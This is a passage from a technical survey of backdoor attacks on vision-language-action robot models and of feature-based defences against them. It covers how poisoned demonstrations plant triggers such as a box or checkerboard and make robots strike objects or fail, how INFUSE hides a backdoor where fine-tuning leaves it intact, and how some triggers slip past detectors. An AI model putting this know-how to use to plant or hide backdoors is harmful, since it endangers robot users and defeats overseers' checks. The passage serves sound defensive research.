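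Poisoned demonstrations teach the wrong action directly, so the trigger only has to change the features enough for later layers to detect it reliably. That change may be very small, and it doesn't have to move the features outside the range seen in clean scenes. Suppose the trigger adds 6 standard deviations to one of the 1,000 independent dimensions in the earlier worked example. A layer that used only this dimension, with a threshold at 3 standard deviations, would misclassify about 1 in 740 clean scenes and the same share of triggered ones, which is reliable enough for a working backdoor. But the Mahalanobis distance over all 1,000 dimensions would have an AUC of only 0.71, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% it would catch about a fifth of the triggered features.

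Training may separate triggered and clean features more than the backdoor requires, since nothing in the objective discourages it. Researchers have to measure how much more, and the published measurements are rough. *TMT* uses t-SNE to plot the tokens that enter the backbone of OpenVLA-OFT, and the triggered queries are shifted but still overlap with clean ones.

The researchers also describe this overlap for BadVLA, even though their monitor separates that attack almost perfectly using the same tokens. The overlap in the BadVLA plot therefore probably comes from the plotting, and the overlap in the other two plots may too. The plots can't establish that GoBA and DropVLA separate the features less than BadVLA does.

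The timing of the alarms is more informative. On tasks it had been trained on, the same monitor also caught nearly all GoBA rollouts. Its GoBA alarms came on average about five queries after the trigger appeared, whereas its BadVLA alarms came immediately. After five queries, a GoBA robot may already be heading for the wrong object, and the monitor may be reacting to that movement rather than to the trigger. The same problem affects the plots if their triggered queries come from rollouts in which the arm has already gone off course.

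They also lack a control. To measure how much of the shift the backdoor causes, researchers would have to show an untampered model the same box and word, with the arm in the same place.

### A compact cluster beside the clean features

Li and colleagues, who developed the Bera defence, also studied poisoned demonstrations, but on physical robots, using OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a VLA for robots with dexterous hands. The triggers were a red bottle cap, a circular block and a checkerboard image, and the wrong actions included hitting a teddy bear and running into the table. The poisoning rate was 30%, far above the 1% and 4% in the poisoning attacks described earlier. In the main test, the checkerboard covered a tenth of the camera's view, and the undefended robots performed the unsafe action in 90% to 97% of triggered trials.

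Li and colleagues found that triggered patches form a compact cluster beside the clean ones. This seems at first to contradict BadVLA, where clean and triggered features end up far apart, almost at right angles.

The two findings may both be right, because BadVLA compares features by cosine in the full feature space, while Bera's cluster appears in a t-SNE plot. Bera depends on triggered patches lying outside the region that clean patches occupy in the full space, and its success on these robots suggests that many triggered patches do. A real difference in gap size is still plausible, because an attacker who poisons demonstrations doesn't need a large gap, but the t-SNE plot can't confirm it.

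The compactness may have little to do with the backdoor. Checkerboard patches look alike, so their features would probably form a tight group in an untampered model too. Li and colleagues don't plot an untampered model with the same trigger, and they don't say which model or trigger their plot shows. BadVLA provides such a baseline with its starting cosine of 0.98, so its cosine is the best evidence among these studies that training itself separated the features.

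Li and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In the shallow layers of the vision network, attention is similar for clean and triggered images. In the deeper layers, it shifts from the objects that matter for the task to the trigger. This suggests that a monitor on early layers would miss much of the backdoor's effect. FLARE's plots of one BadNets attack on image classifiers, by contrast, show less separation in the deeper layers. The two results don't directly conflict, because attention maps don't measure how far apart features lie, but together they leave it unclear which layer a defender could safely monitor by default.

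### Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

If a user fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations, this may weaken the backdoor, the separation between triggered and clean features, or both. Published results for BadVLA differ on how much.

*BadVLA* reports that a backdoor planted in a model for one LIBERO suite survives fine-tuning on clean data from another. Across the twelve combinations of original and new suite, the attack success rate ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged about 93%.

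Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Inject Once Survive Later* that the backdoor mostly disappears after fine-tuning. They planted BadVLA while training a model on LIBERO-90, the 90 LIBERO tasks outside the four usual suites, and then fine-tuned it on each of those suites as a user would. The attack success rate then averaged 31.7%. The table gives both groups' results for OpenVLA models, calculated with the same formula. The figures from *BadVLA* are averages over the three suites in which the backdoor could have started.

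| Suite used for clean fine-tuning | Attack success, *BadVLA* | Attack success, Zhou and colleagues | Task success without trigger, Zhou and colleagues' test | Task success with trigger, Zhou and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.1% | 41.8% | 92.4% | 54.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.5% | 36.3% | 95.5% | 60.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 87.6% | 22.9% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 88.9% | 25.9% | 85.0% | 66.4% |

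BadVLA's effectiveness declined unevenly, although Zhou and colleagues write that it "collapses". The trigger still lowered task success by 38 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial, but by less than eight on LIBERO-Goal. Much of BadVLA's 22.9% score on LIBERO-Goal reflects failures that happen without any trigger, because the formula compares the backdoored model with an untampered one that succeeds about 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. BadVLA's average score on that model was 45.2%, and the trigger still cut task success on LIBERO-Goal from 89.8% to 20.4%.

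The two groups tested different situations. LIBERO-90 has nine times as many tasks as each of the single suites in which *BadVLA* planted its backdoor. Zhou and colleagues also object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. BadVLA's second stage keeps the perception module fixed, but the paper doesn't say whether the later fine-tuning did the same. If it did, the triggered features stayed where the attacker had put them, which would help explain why the backdoor survived. Updating the whole model would not hold those features in place.

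The evidence in *Inject Once Survive Later* also has a gap, because the main text does not explain how its BadVLA model was trained on LIBERO-90. It is therefore unclear how far apart clean and triggered features were before the user's fine-tuning began. This matters because a poorly planted backdoor would also fade quickly. Each group was arguing for its own attack, so neither result is an independent test.

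Zhou and colleagues propose INFUSE, an attack that uses poisoned demonstrations with an everyday object, such as a blue mug, as the trigger. They compared how much clean fine-tuning changes the different parts of a VLA. The vision networks, the projector and the backbone change 100 to 1,000 times less than both the action head, which produces the final actions, and the small network that reads in the robot's own state. INFUSE confines the backdoor to the parts that change little. After the user's fine-tuning, its attack success rate averaged 95.3% on OpenVLA, compared with 10.8% for a version confined to the parts that change most.

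INFUSE also persisted on a physical Franka arm, with an average attack success rate of 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA. These figures are less certain than the simulated ones because even the untampered model completed only 29.3% of its clean trials. For example, on the task of putting an object into a box, BadVLA's task success rate fell from 17% to 7% with the trigger, and the formula converts that ten-point drop to an attack success rate of 57.7%.

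INFUSE plants its backdoor in parts of the model that a defender can monitor. The action head plays no part in planting it, and the user later retrains that head on clean data, so a wrong action that survives must begin with changed features in the vision networks, the projector or the backbone. The change need not be large, because INFUSE's training objective has no term that rewards distance between clean and triggered features. Zhou and colleagues support their claim that the backdoor persists with success rates, attention that stays on the trigger and trajectories that still deviate, but they do not measure that distance.

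The same measurements make BadVLA's decline puzzling, since its separation arises in the perception module, which fine-tuning hardly changes. Small changes there may have been enough to move the triggered features closer to the clean ones, in which case a monitor would stop raising alarms as the backdoor faded. Or the triggered features may have stayed far from the clean ones while the backbone and action head adapted to them, and a monitor would keep raising alarms about a trigger that now did less harm.

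Success rates can't distinguish these cases. Fu and colleagues, who study both BadVLA and INFUSE, note that work on existing defences rarely explains what a triggered VLA representation looks like. A direct test would measure the distance between clean and triggered features on the same pairs of scenes, before and after the user's fine-tuning. *TMT* already collects suitable pairs for its repair method by carrying out the same actions in a clean and a triggered copy of each scene, but it doesn't report the distance between their features.

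## Feature-based detectors built for classifiers and game-playing agents

The idea of finding backdoors through a model's features comes from work on image classifiers. Two papers from 2018 introduced activation clustering and spectral signatures, the methods that later researchers built on. Both methods search a training set for poisoned examples, using the features of a network trained on it. Researchers then applied the idea to game-playing agents, image encoders and language models, where the defender often has neither the training data nor class labels.

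### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, consider an attacker who can add mislabelled examples to the training data but doesn't control the training itself. In one of their tests, the attacker adds a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network then puts these stop signs in the same class as real speed limits, but for a different reason, and Chen and colleagues expected the difference to show in its last hidden layer. Their method has five steps:

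1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and sort them by class.
3. Within each class, reduce the activations to ten dimensions by independent component analysis.
4. Split each class into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.
5. Check whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. One check is cluster size. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters held 15% and 85% of the examples, while the smaller cluster in a clean class held at least 30%. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. In nine of ten tests, the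 new network assigned at least 90% of the poisoned examples to the class they came from.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on street signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was an invented signature at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues also repaired a digit classifier by relabelling the poisoned examples and training it further on them. This took 14 passes through those examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data set.

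Later results were less favourable. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the features of poisoned and clean examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a small colour photograph. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the silhouette scores of clean and triggered sets overlapped for triggers that work on unpoisoned models. Even in the original study, the class of warning signs scored 0.09 whether or not it was poisoned.

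### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume a similar attacker but look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, they subtract the mean feature $\bar z$ from every example's feature $z_i$ and use singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each example's outlier score is

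$$\tau_i=\big((z_i-\bar z)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender sets an upper limit on how many examples could be poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They poisoned one class by adding 250 or 500 images from another, each with a small coloured mark, sometimes a single pixel. In the eight attacks among their main results, the method left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images in the data. With 250, it left at most 57. Even in that worst case, retraining cut the share of triggered test images classified as the attacker's class from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The same procedure failed on raw pixels. Simpler scores, such as a feature's length or its projection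 onto a random direction, also didn't separate poisoned images from clean ones well enough.

The method works because a small group of shifted examples adds variance along the direction of the shift. Suppose a share $e$ of a class is poisoned and the poisoned features lie a distance $\delta$ from the clean ones on average. If the clean mean is 0, the mean of the mixture is $e\delta$. The clean examples' mean is $e\delta$ away from it and the poisoned examples' mean is $(1-e)\delta$ away, so the variance along the shift grows by

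$$(1-e)(e\delta)^2+e\big((1-e)\delta\big)^2=e(1-e)\,\delta^2$$

If poisoned and clean features otherwise vary equally, the variance in directions at right angles to the shift stays the same. For $v$ to point along the shift, the variance there must exceed $\sigma^2$, the variance in the widest clean direction. If clean features hardly vary along the shift, the added variance has to do this alone, which requires

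$$\delta>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{e(1-e)}}$$

The shift must exceed about 4.6 standard deviations of the clean features, measured along the direction in which they vary most, when $e=5\%$, and about 10 when $e=1\%$. A smaller shift is enough if clean features also vary in the direction of the shift.

Tran and colleagues prove that under a stricter condition, $\delta^2\ge 6\sigma^2/e$, some cutoff on the distance from the mean along $v$ separates clean from poisoned examples, misclassifying less than a fraction $e$ of each. When $e$ is 5%, the condition requires $\delta$ to be at least about 11 standard deviations.

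Their published statistics allow a rough check. In two attacks that appear to have added 500 poisoned images to 5,000, the class mean moved by 6.2 and 7.3. The class mean moves by $e$ times the distance between the poisoned and clean means, where $e$ is the poisoned share, here 1/11, so those distances were about 68 and 81. The singular values give standard deviations of about 17 and 14 in the widest clean direction. The distances were therefore about 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations, above the 3.5 required by the simple formula at this share but below the 8.1 required by the theorem. The method still removed nearly all the poison, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

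This also shows how much poisoned examples in the data help the defender. In the second worked example above, a trigger added 3 standard deviations to one of 1,000 independent dimensions, and a Mahalanobis distance fitted on clean data had an AUC of only 0.56. If triggered examples made up 5% of the data, the variance in that dimension would rise from 1 to 1.43, the highest of any dimension. With enough examples, the spectral method would find that dimension, and its score would reach an AUC of about 0.96. In a clean reference set, $e$ is 0, so the trigger adds no variance and the direction of greatest variance reflects only how ordinary scenes differ.

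### What the user of a robot model lacks

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need a training set that contains the poisoned examples, and class labels to divide it by. They also assume that the poisoned examples are concentrated in a target class and are a minority there. These assumptions persist in newer work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still searches a training set label by label, for models that process program code. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) repairs a trained model without its poisoned data, but still assumes a classifier with one target class and needs a little clean training data.

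Someone who downloads a robot model usually has the weights and perhaps some clean rollouts. The nearest thing OpenVLA has to a class label is the bin it picks for each number in an action, but two scenes that call for the same small movement to the left may have nothing else in common. Some attacks, such as BadVLA, have no target class and only make the robot fail. The user could apply the spectral method to recordings from a working robot, in the hope that some contain the trigger. But if only one query in 10,000 does, the trigger must shift the features by more than 100 standard deviations for the variance it adds to stand out.

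Differences between classes may also account for some of the separation between poisoned and clean features. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poisoned stop sign still looks much like a stop sign, and that the network must already distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs to classify clean images correctly. In one of their plots, poisoned digits lie close to clean digits of their original class. A monitor that compared them with clean digits of every class might therefore not flag them.

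Tran and colleagues instead attribute the separation to training, which amplifies the trigger because it is a strong clue to the label. Amplification could also happen in a robot model, but the difference between classes has no obvious equivalent there, because a triggered scene with a bowl on a table has to stand out from clean scenes of the same kind. Neither study measures how much each effect contributes, which would require comparing, for example, the features of aeroplane images with and without the trigger.

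### Projecting what a game-playing agent sees

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a situation much closer to that of a robot's owner. The user downloads an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it for a while in a setting free of triggers, as someone might test a self-driving car on a closed track.

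The defence uses what the agent observes during this clean period. Bharti and colleagues compute the covariance of the observations and keep the $d$ directions in which they vary most, which they call the safe subspace. From then on, they project every observation onto this subspace before passing it to the agent. If the trigger $f$ lies entirely at right angles to the subspace, the projection $P$ removes it from any observation $s$:

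$$P(s+f)=Ps+Pf=Ps$$

The method works on the agent's inputs, not its features, and removes triggers without raising an alarm. But the length of the removed part could serve as an alarm score. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it would respond to changes in directions where clean data hardly vary.

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses. The proof requires the trigger to lie outside the safe subspace, observations to stay bounded on average, and the agent's action probabilities to change gradually with what it observes. The loss is then at most

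$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}+\eta$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the action probabilities can change, $\gamma$ is the discount factor that sets the weight of future rewards, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean observations in each discarded direction. The last term, $\eta$, comes from estimating the subspace from a finite sample, and the number of clean observations required grows as $1/\eta^2$. The guarantee can be very loose. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the total discounted reward is at most 100, while the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless the discarded directions contain almost no variance.

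Bharti and colleagues tested a defense in two games that projects the agent's observations onto a subspace estimated from clean samples. In a boxing game, the agent observes 32 bytes of the console's memory, and the attacker uses as the trigger a byte that is always zero in clean play. A couple of dozen clean samples were enough to restore the agent's normal score. In Breakout, the agent observes four consecutive screens, a total of 28,224 pixel values, and a 6-by-6-pixel square in a corner triggers it to stop moving. The projection again restored the normal score, but it kept about 20,000 dimensions and needed tens of thousands of clean samples. The trigger got through if the projection kept too many dimensions, while keeping too few removed information the agent needed.

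*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the subspace defence to agents that control mobile radio networks. It makes the same assumption about where the trigger lies and reports full recovery from as few as eight clean observations. The defence is harder to apply to a robot's camera images, which have 150,528 colour values each at OpenVLA's resolution, while 2,500 clean images span at most 2,500 dimensions. The projection would erase much of anything new in a scene, including harmless changes such as a different cup as well as triggers.

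### Looking for triggers in an agent's activations

An attacker can also get around the defence by using a trigger that breaks its assumption about where the trigger lies. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, planted a backdoor in a Breakout agent with a missing brick as the trigger. The rules of the game would never leave a gap in that position, but the screen otherwise looks ordinary because bricks disappear all the time. The projection left the gap in place, and the agent's score didn't recover. Computing the defence also took several days, longer than training the agent.

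Vyas and colleagues then examined the agent's internal activations, this time in a grid world where the layout changes each episode and the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. When extra lava squares line up with the main river of lava to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Without the cross, it succeeded in about 95% of episodes, as did an agent without the backdoor.

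Their detector learns only from clean episodes. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 such episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The count is necessary because even in clean play, each neuron falls outside this example range about 4% of the time. The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and falsely flagged 3% of clean ones. The highest AUC was 0.98 (0.96 in the paper's introduction).

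This design needs no poisoned examples, labels or target class, so a robot's owner could copy it. But the reported rates are probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues compared nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds and identified the best combination by its results on triggered episodes, which a defender wouldn't have. The clean episodes used for fitting and testing also came from the same game, so the false-alarm rate doesn't show how the detector would do on a new task.

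It is also unclear whether the signal comes from the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues compared 3,219 activation samples with the trigger in view with 3,682 samples with the goal in view, and found statistically significant differences in many neurons. But the trigger, a cross of lava, looks different from a goal square, so an agent without a backdoor might also react differently to them. They had trained such an agent but don't report its activations for the same comparison. They conclude that activations reveal a trigger however well an attacker hides it in the environment, a strong claim given that the evidence comes from one trigger in one game.

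### Checking an encoder against its own input

An image encoder turns pictures into features that other people use for their own tasks, and the vision networks in OpenVLA are such encoders. A backdoored encoder might give a triggered picture of a cat the features of an aeroplane, so that every classifier built on it misclassifies the picture. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) show in *DeDe* that some early attacks put triggered features in a separate cluster, which ordinary clustering finds easily. A later attack, DRUPE, limits the distance between the triggered and clean feature distributions, which defeats detectors that rely on such clusters.

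DeDe instead tests whether a feature matches the picture it came from. Hou and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct a picture from the encoder's feature for the whole picture and a few randomly chosen patches of the original. The patches supply details such as colour and texture that the encoder discards. They usually miss most of a small trigger, so the decoder has little chance to learn how the trigger changes the feature.

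When an image of a cat is clean, the feature and the patches agree, and the reconstruction resembles the original. If the image contains a trigger, the feature matches an aeroplane while the patches still show a cat, so the decoder may produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or nonsense. The detection score is the difference between the reconstruction and the input. Hou and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of encoder, including CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. They report higher detection accuracy than earlier methods, even against attacks that hide the trigger or mix its features with clean ones.

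DeDe can work even when triggered and clean features have exactly the same distribution, because it receives the picture as well as the feature. A detector given only the feature could do no better than chance in that case. DeDe needs no labels, and it can be trained on pictures from a public collection or on the encoder's own training data, of which up to about 1% may be poisoned.

The method's central assumption is that triggered features misrepresent the picture, as when a cat is encoded as an aeroplane, and this fits some robot attacks poorly. GoBA's trigger is a real box on the table, and the backdoored model may encode the box accurately before its backbone turns that information into the wrong movement. The reconstruction would then be accurate and the score low. BadVLA's displaced features should be easier to catch, although a decoder may also reconstruct an unfamiliar kitchen badly,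 which could cause a false alarm.

### Detectors for language and multimodal models

Like a VLA, a model that answers questions about pictures combines an image with text. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues found that a visual trigger can make such a model almost ignore the question. A backdoored version of LLaVA attended more to the image and less to the text when answering triggered inputs than when answering clean ones.

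The detector Trap on Text keeps the picture, replaces every token of the question with a random one, and compares the model's two answers. If they share a phrase of some minimum length, the input is suspicious. The detector then checks how much the replacement changed the model's uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of its output probabilities. Replacing the question normally makes the model much less certain, so a small change confirms the suspicion. The method needs the model's output probabilities, but not clean reference data or access to the model's weights or features.

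Trap on Text is built for attacks that produce a fixed answer, such as a refusal. A robot under GoBA might also head for the box regardless of the instruction, so a similar test might detect that attack. With DropVLA, scrambling the instruction would remove the word "carefully", which is half of the trigger, so the robot's behaviour would change and the input would look clean. An untampered robot model that has learned to guess its task from the scene would also be insensitive to the instruction, and could cause false alarms.

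According to *TMT*, Hu and colleagues' DUP-MS (2026) uses internal features, combining a Mahalanobis distance with spectral statistics of how the features change from one layer to the next. The distance uses a single mean and covariance for all clean inputs, rather than one mean per class, so it needs no labels and could apply to a robot model. The spectral statistics could catch an input whose features look normal at one layer but change unusually in later layers.

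Ignoring classes makes the distance less sensitive, because the covariance then includes the differences between classes as well as the variation within them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that features are normally distributed along one direction with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, that class means are normally distributed along it with a standard deviation of 5, and that a trigger shifts features along it by 4. The shift is 4 standard deviations when measured against the feature's own class. The distance along that direction then has an AUC of 0.995, given that it treats deviations on either side of the mean alike. The shift is only 0.8 standard deviations when measured against all classes together, and the AUC falls to 0.59.

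Tasks play the role for a robot that classes play for a classifier. A user who knows the current task could compare its features with those from clean rollouts of the same task, but no such rollouts exist for a task the robot has never done. *TMT* adapted DeDe and DUP-MS to VLAs, and both detected few triggers on unseen tasks.

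## Detectors that read a robot model's features while it runs

Bera, TMT and TrustVLA are detectors built specifically for VLAs. Each learns from clean data what normal features look like and checks new inputs as the robot works. Bera checks image patches in the vision network, before they reach the backbone. TMT checks the tokens that enter the backbone and how they change from one layer to the next. TrustVLA tracks a measure of uncertainty through all the backbone's layers.

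### Bera: unusual patches that also draw attention

Bera's first test is the patch-by-patch Mahalanobis distance introduced earlier. Li and colleagues take the patch features from the last layer of the vision network and use about a fifth of the successful episodes as the clean reference set. The threshold is either the chi-square quantile or the matching quantile of the clean distances. All patches share one mean and covariance, so the distance does not depend on a patch's position in the image or on the robot's task. A patch of bare table therefore counts as normal even where the target object should be.

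OpenVLA's grid has 256 patches per image, so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean patches would produce an average of 2.6 false flags per clean image. If the errors were independent, 92% of clean images would have at least one. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so real errors would probably cluster in fewer images, but the average would be the same.

To leave 99% of clean images unflagged, the false-positive rate per patch would have to fall to about 0.004%. If clean features were normally distributed in 768 dimensions, a common width for vision networks, this would raise the threshold only from about 860 to about 930. But real features may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. The defender would then have to use data to estimate the distance that only one clean patch in 25,000 exceeds. A higher threshold would also miss more triggered patches, which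 matters if they lie close to the clean ones, as Li and colleagues found.

Bera instead adds a second test, based on attention. For each layer from the middle of the vision network to the end, it averages the attention weights over the layer's attention heads. It then computes how much attention patch $j$ receives on average from all $T$ tokens:

$$v_j=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bar A_{ij}$$

A Gaussian mixture model sorts the patches into six groups by this value, and Bera keeps the group with the highest average. Bera then combines the groups kept across layers and flags a patch as part of a trigger only if it is in the combined groups and its distance is above the threshold. If the combined groups held a tenth of the patches, and false flags were unrelated to attention, the average number of false flags per clean image would fall from 2.6 to 0.26.

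The filter compares each patch's attention only with that of other patches in the same image, not with a normal level. Every image has a most-attended group, so only the distance test can show that something is wrong. The object the robot is about to grasp also draws attention, so a harmless but unfamiliar object could pass both tests. The number of groups seems arbitrary too. Li and colleagues chose six to match the robot arm's six joints, but the number of joints has no clear connection to how attention divides among image patches.

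Even 0.26 false flags per image would be too many for an alarm that stops the robot. If errors were independent, about 23% of clean images would have at least one false flag, and so would nearly every rollout of 50 queries. Bera can tolerate more errors because it masks the suspicious patches and reconstructs the picture instead of stopping the robot. Errors also had less chance to accumulate in Li and colleagues' data, because each demonstration pairs one picture, taken before the movement, with the whole sequence of joint positions.

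Li and colleagues don't report detection or false-alarm rates, so the evidence for Bera's detection is indirect. In each of eight combinations of model and task, Bera reduced the number of successes in 30 clean trials by at most one, so any false alarms did little harm.

They also removed parts of Bera on DexGraspVLA and scored each version by the average of two percentages: the clean success rate and the share of triggered trials without the unsafe action. The full method scored 87.5, compared with about 47 for an undefended robot. The score was 78.8 without the attention filter and 57.5 without the distance test, so the distance test seems to account for most of the improvement. But because the score combines detection with image repair, we can't tell from it whether the filter helped by reducing false flags on clean images or by masking triggered images more accurately.

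Bera was less effective against the red bottle cap than against the checkerboard or the circular block. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the cap fits more naturally into the scene. Its patches probably also look more like those of ordinary objects, which would make their Mahalanobis distance smaller.

### TMT's token branch

TMT has two branches, and either can raise an alarm. The token branch examines the tokens that enter the backbone. These tokens form a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. In OpenVLA, $d$ is 4,096, according to *ROCKET* (2026).

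The branch learns the distribution of clean tokens by flow matching, a technique that researchers normally use to generate images or robot actions from random noise. Training mixes the clean tokens with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$Z=(1-t)X+t\epsilon$$

A network $f$ receives the mixture $Z$, the proportion $t$ and a context $c$, and learns to predict $\epsilon-X$, the direction from the data to the noise. The context is the average of all the tokens from the previous policy query, or zero for the first query. While the robot runs, TMT adds no noise, so $t=0$ and $Z=X$. The noise is independent of the tokens and averages zero, so the best prediction is $-X$. The score is the squared difference between this value and the network's output:

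$$s_{\mathrm M}(X;c)=\frac{\|X+f(X,0;c)\|^2}{Nd}$$

The correct output at $t=0$ is thus the input with its sign reversed. A network that learned this rule perfectly would give every input a score of zero, with or without the trigger. The token branch can detect triggers only because its network, trained on clean tokens, makes larger errors on unfamiliar tokens.

The first worked example suggests where those errors should be largest. Suppose clean tokens are normally distributed along one direction with standard deviation $\sigma$. To make the best prediction, the network has to multiply the mixture's deviation from its mean by

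$$\frac{t-(1-t)\sigma^2}{(1-t)^2\sigma^2+t^2}$$

This factor is −1 at $t=0$ for every $\sigma$. At $t=0.1$, it is −1.1 if $\sigma=10$ but 5.0 if $\sigma=0.1$. A network whose output changes smoothly with $t$ will have trouble fitting the rapid change at small $\sigma$, so its output at $t=0$ may be wrong for deviations along the narrow direction. A trigger that shifts tokens in a direction where clean tokens hardly vary should then raise the score, much as it would raise a Mahalanobis distance. But a particular trained network is not guaranteed to make larger errors on triggered tokens than on clean ones.

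The choice of $t$ made little difference to detection. Scoring halfway between data and noise gave the same AUCs as scoring at $t=0$ for all three attacks on familiar tasks. Averaging over eight values of $t$ did not improve detection either, and it took 27.37 milliseconds, compared with 3.35 milliseconds for scoring at $t=0$. The 3.35 milliseconds does not include the transition branch, only the token branch.

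The context from the previous query made a larger difference. Without it, TMT's AUC against GoBA on familiar tasks fell from 0.996 to 0.921, and its average delay rose from 3.1 to 6.7 queries. This is probably because clean tokens vary less once the network has information about the current scene, which makes a given shift easier to detect. But if the trigger stays in view, it also becomes part of the context from the next query on.

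The score averages the error over all tokens, so a trigger that changes only a few tokens has to change them a lot to raise the score noticeably. The network consists of four residual blocks of a type that normally processes each token separately. If TMT uses them that way, the branch can detect an unusual token but not an unusual combination of ordinary tokens, such as the two parts of DropVLA's trigger.

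### TMT's transition branch

The transition branch examines how each backbone layer changes the tokens. If $H_\ell$ is the token matrix at depth $\ell$, the change from one depth to the next is

$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the typical size of the change in clean data. A single small transformer, $g$, learns to predict $\Delta_\ell$ from $H_\ell$ for every $\ell$. The score at a chosen depth is the average squared error over the $K$ tokens with the largest errors:

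$$s_{\mathrm D}=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I_K}\big\|\big[g(H_\ell,\ell)-\Delta_\ell\big]_i\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal I_K$ is the set of those $K$ tokens. Using only the largest errors keeps a trigger that affects a few tokens from being lost in the average.

A backbone layer applies the same fixed calculation to every input, so $H_\ell$ determines $\Delta_\ell$. If $g$ reproduced the layer exactly, it would also predict the changes in triggered queries, and the score would be zero. But $g$ is a rough approximation that uses two layers to approximate all 32 of OpenVLA's, and it has been trained only on clean queries. A high score therefore means that the tokens are in a region where the layer's output differs from $g$'s prediction. This could help on new tasks if the backbone processes unfamiliar tokens much as it does familiar ones.

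TMT chooses which depth to monitor only after a first suspicious incident on a familiar task. After both networks have been trained on clean rollouts, the robot keeps performing the same tasks until the token branch flags a rollout. TMT then compares that rollout's prediction errors at every depth with those from clean rollouts. If the errors also deviate enough over the whole rollout, TMT treats the rollout as a confirmed incident and selects the depth with the largest standardised excess. It monitors that depth from then on, including on new tasks.

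Nobody has to label the incident as an attack, because the confirmation uses only TMT's own scores. But the incident still shows where in the backbone to look, which clean data can't, much like knowing which dimension to watch in the second worked example. *TMT*'s results on unseen tasks therefore describe a detector that already has information from an incident.

Before an incident, the user has only the token branch, which may well miss a trigger that first appears during an unfamiliar task. If the incident is a false alarm, TMT would select a depth unrelated to any backdoor. A depth that suits one backdoor also may not suit another in the same model.

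The alarm thresholds come from clean rollouts that TMT didn't use for training. For the token branch, TMT takes the highest score in each clean rollout and sets the threshold at

$$\tau_{\mathrm M}=Q_{0.99}+\mathrm{MAD}$$

Here $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile of those highest scores, and MAD is their median absolute deviation, the typical distance from their median. Using each rollout's highest score controls the false-alarm rate directly, whereas small error rates per query would add up.

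For the transition branch, TMT estimates the probability that a clean rollout would reach a score as high as the current one, and raises an alarm if this probability is small enough. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of clean rollouts. With 50, for example, TMT can't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred score from a one-in-a-thousand score.

### TrustVLA: uncertainty through the backbone

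TrustVLA, by Fu and colleagues, adapts a method that treats a classifier's outputs as evidence for each class. At every backbone layer, it takes each token's feature $h$ and applies the language-model head, the matrix that converts the backbone's final features into a score for each entry in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into positive amounts of evidence and adds them up. With $V$ vocabulary entries and $w_k$ as the head's weights for entry $k$,

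$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp(w_k\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

EU stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is close to one half when there is almost no evidence and approaches 0 as the evidence grows.

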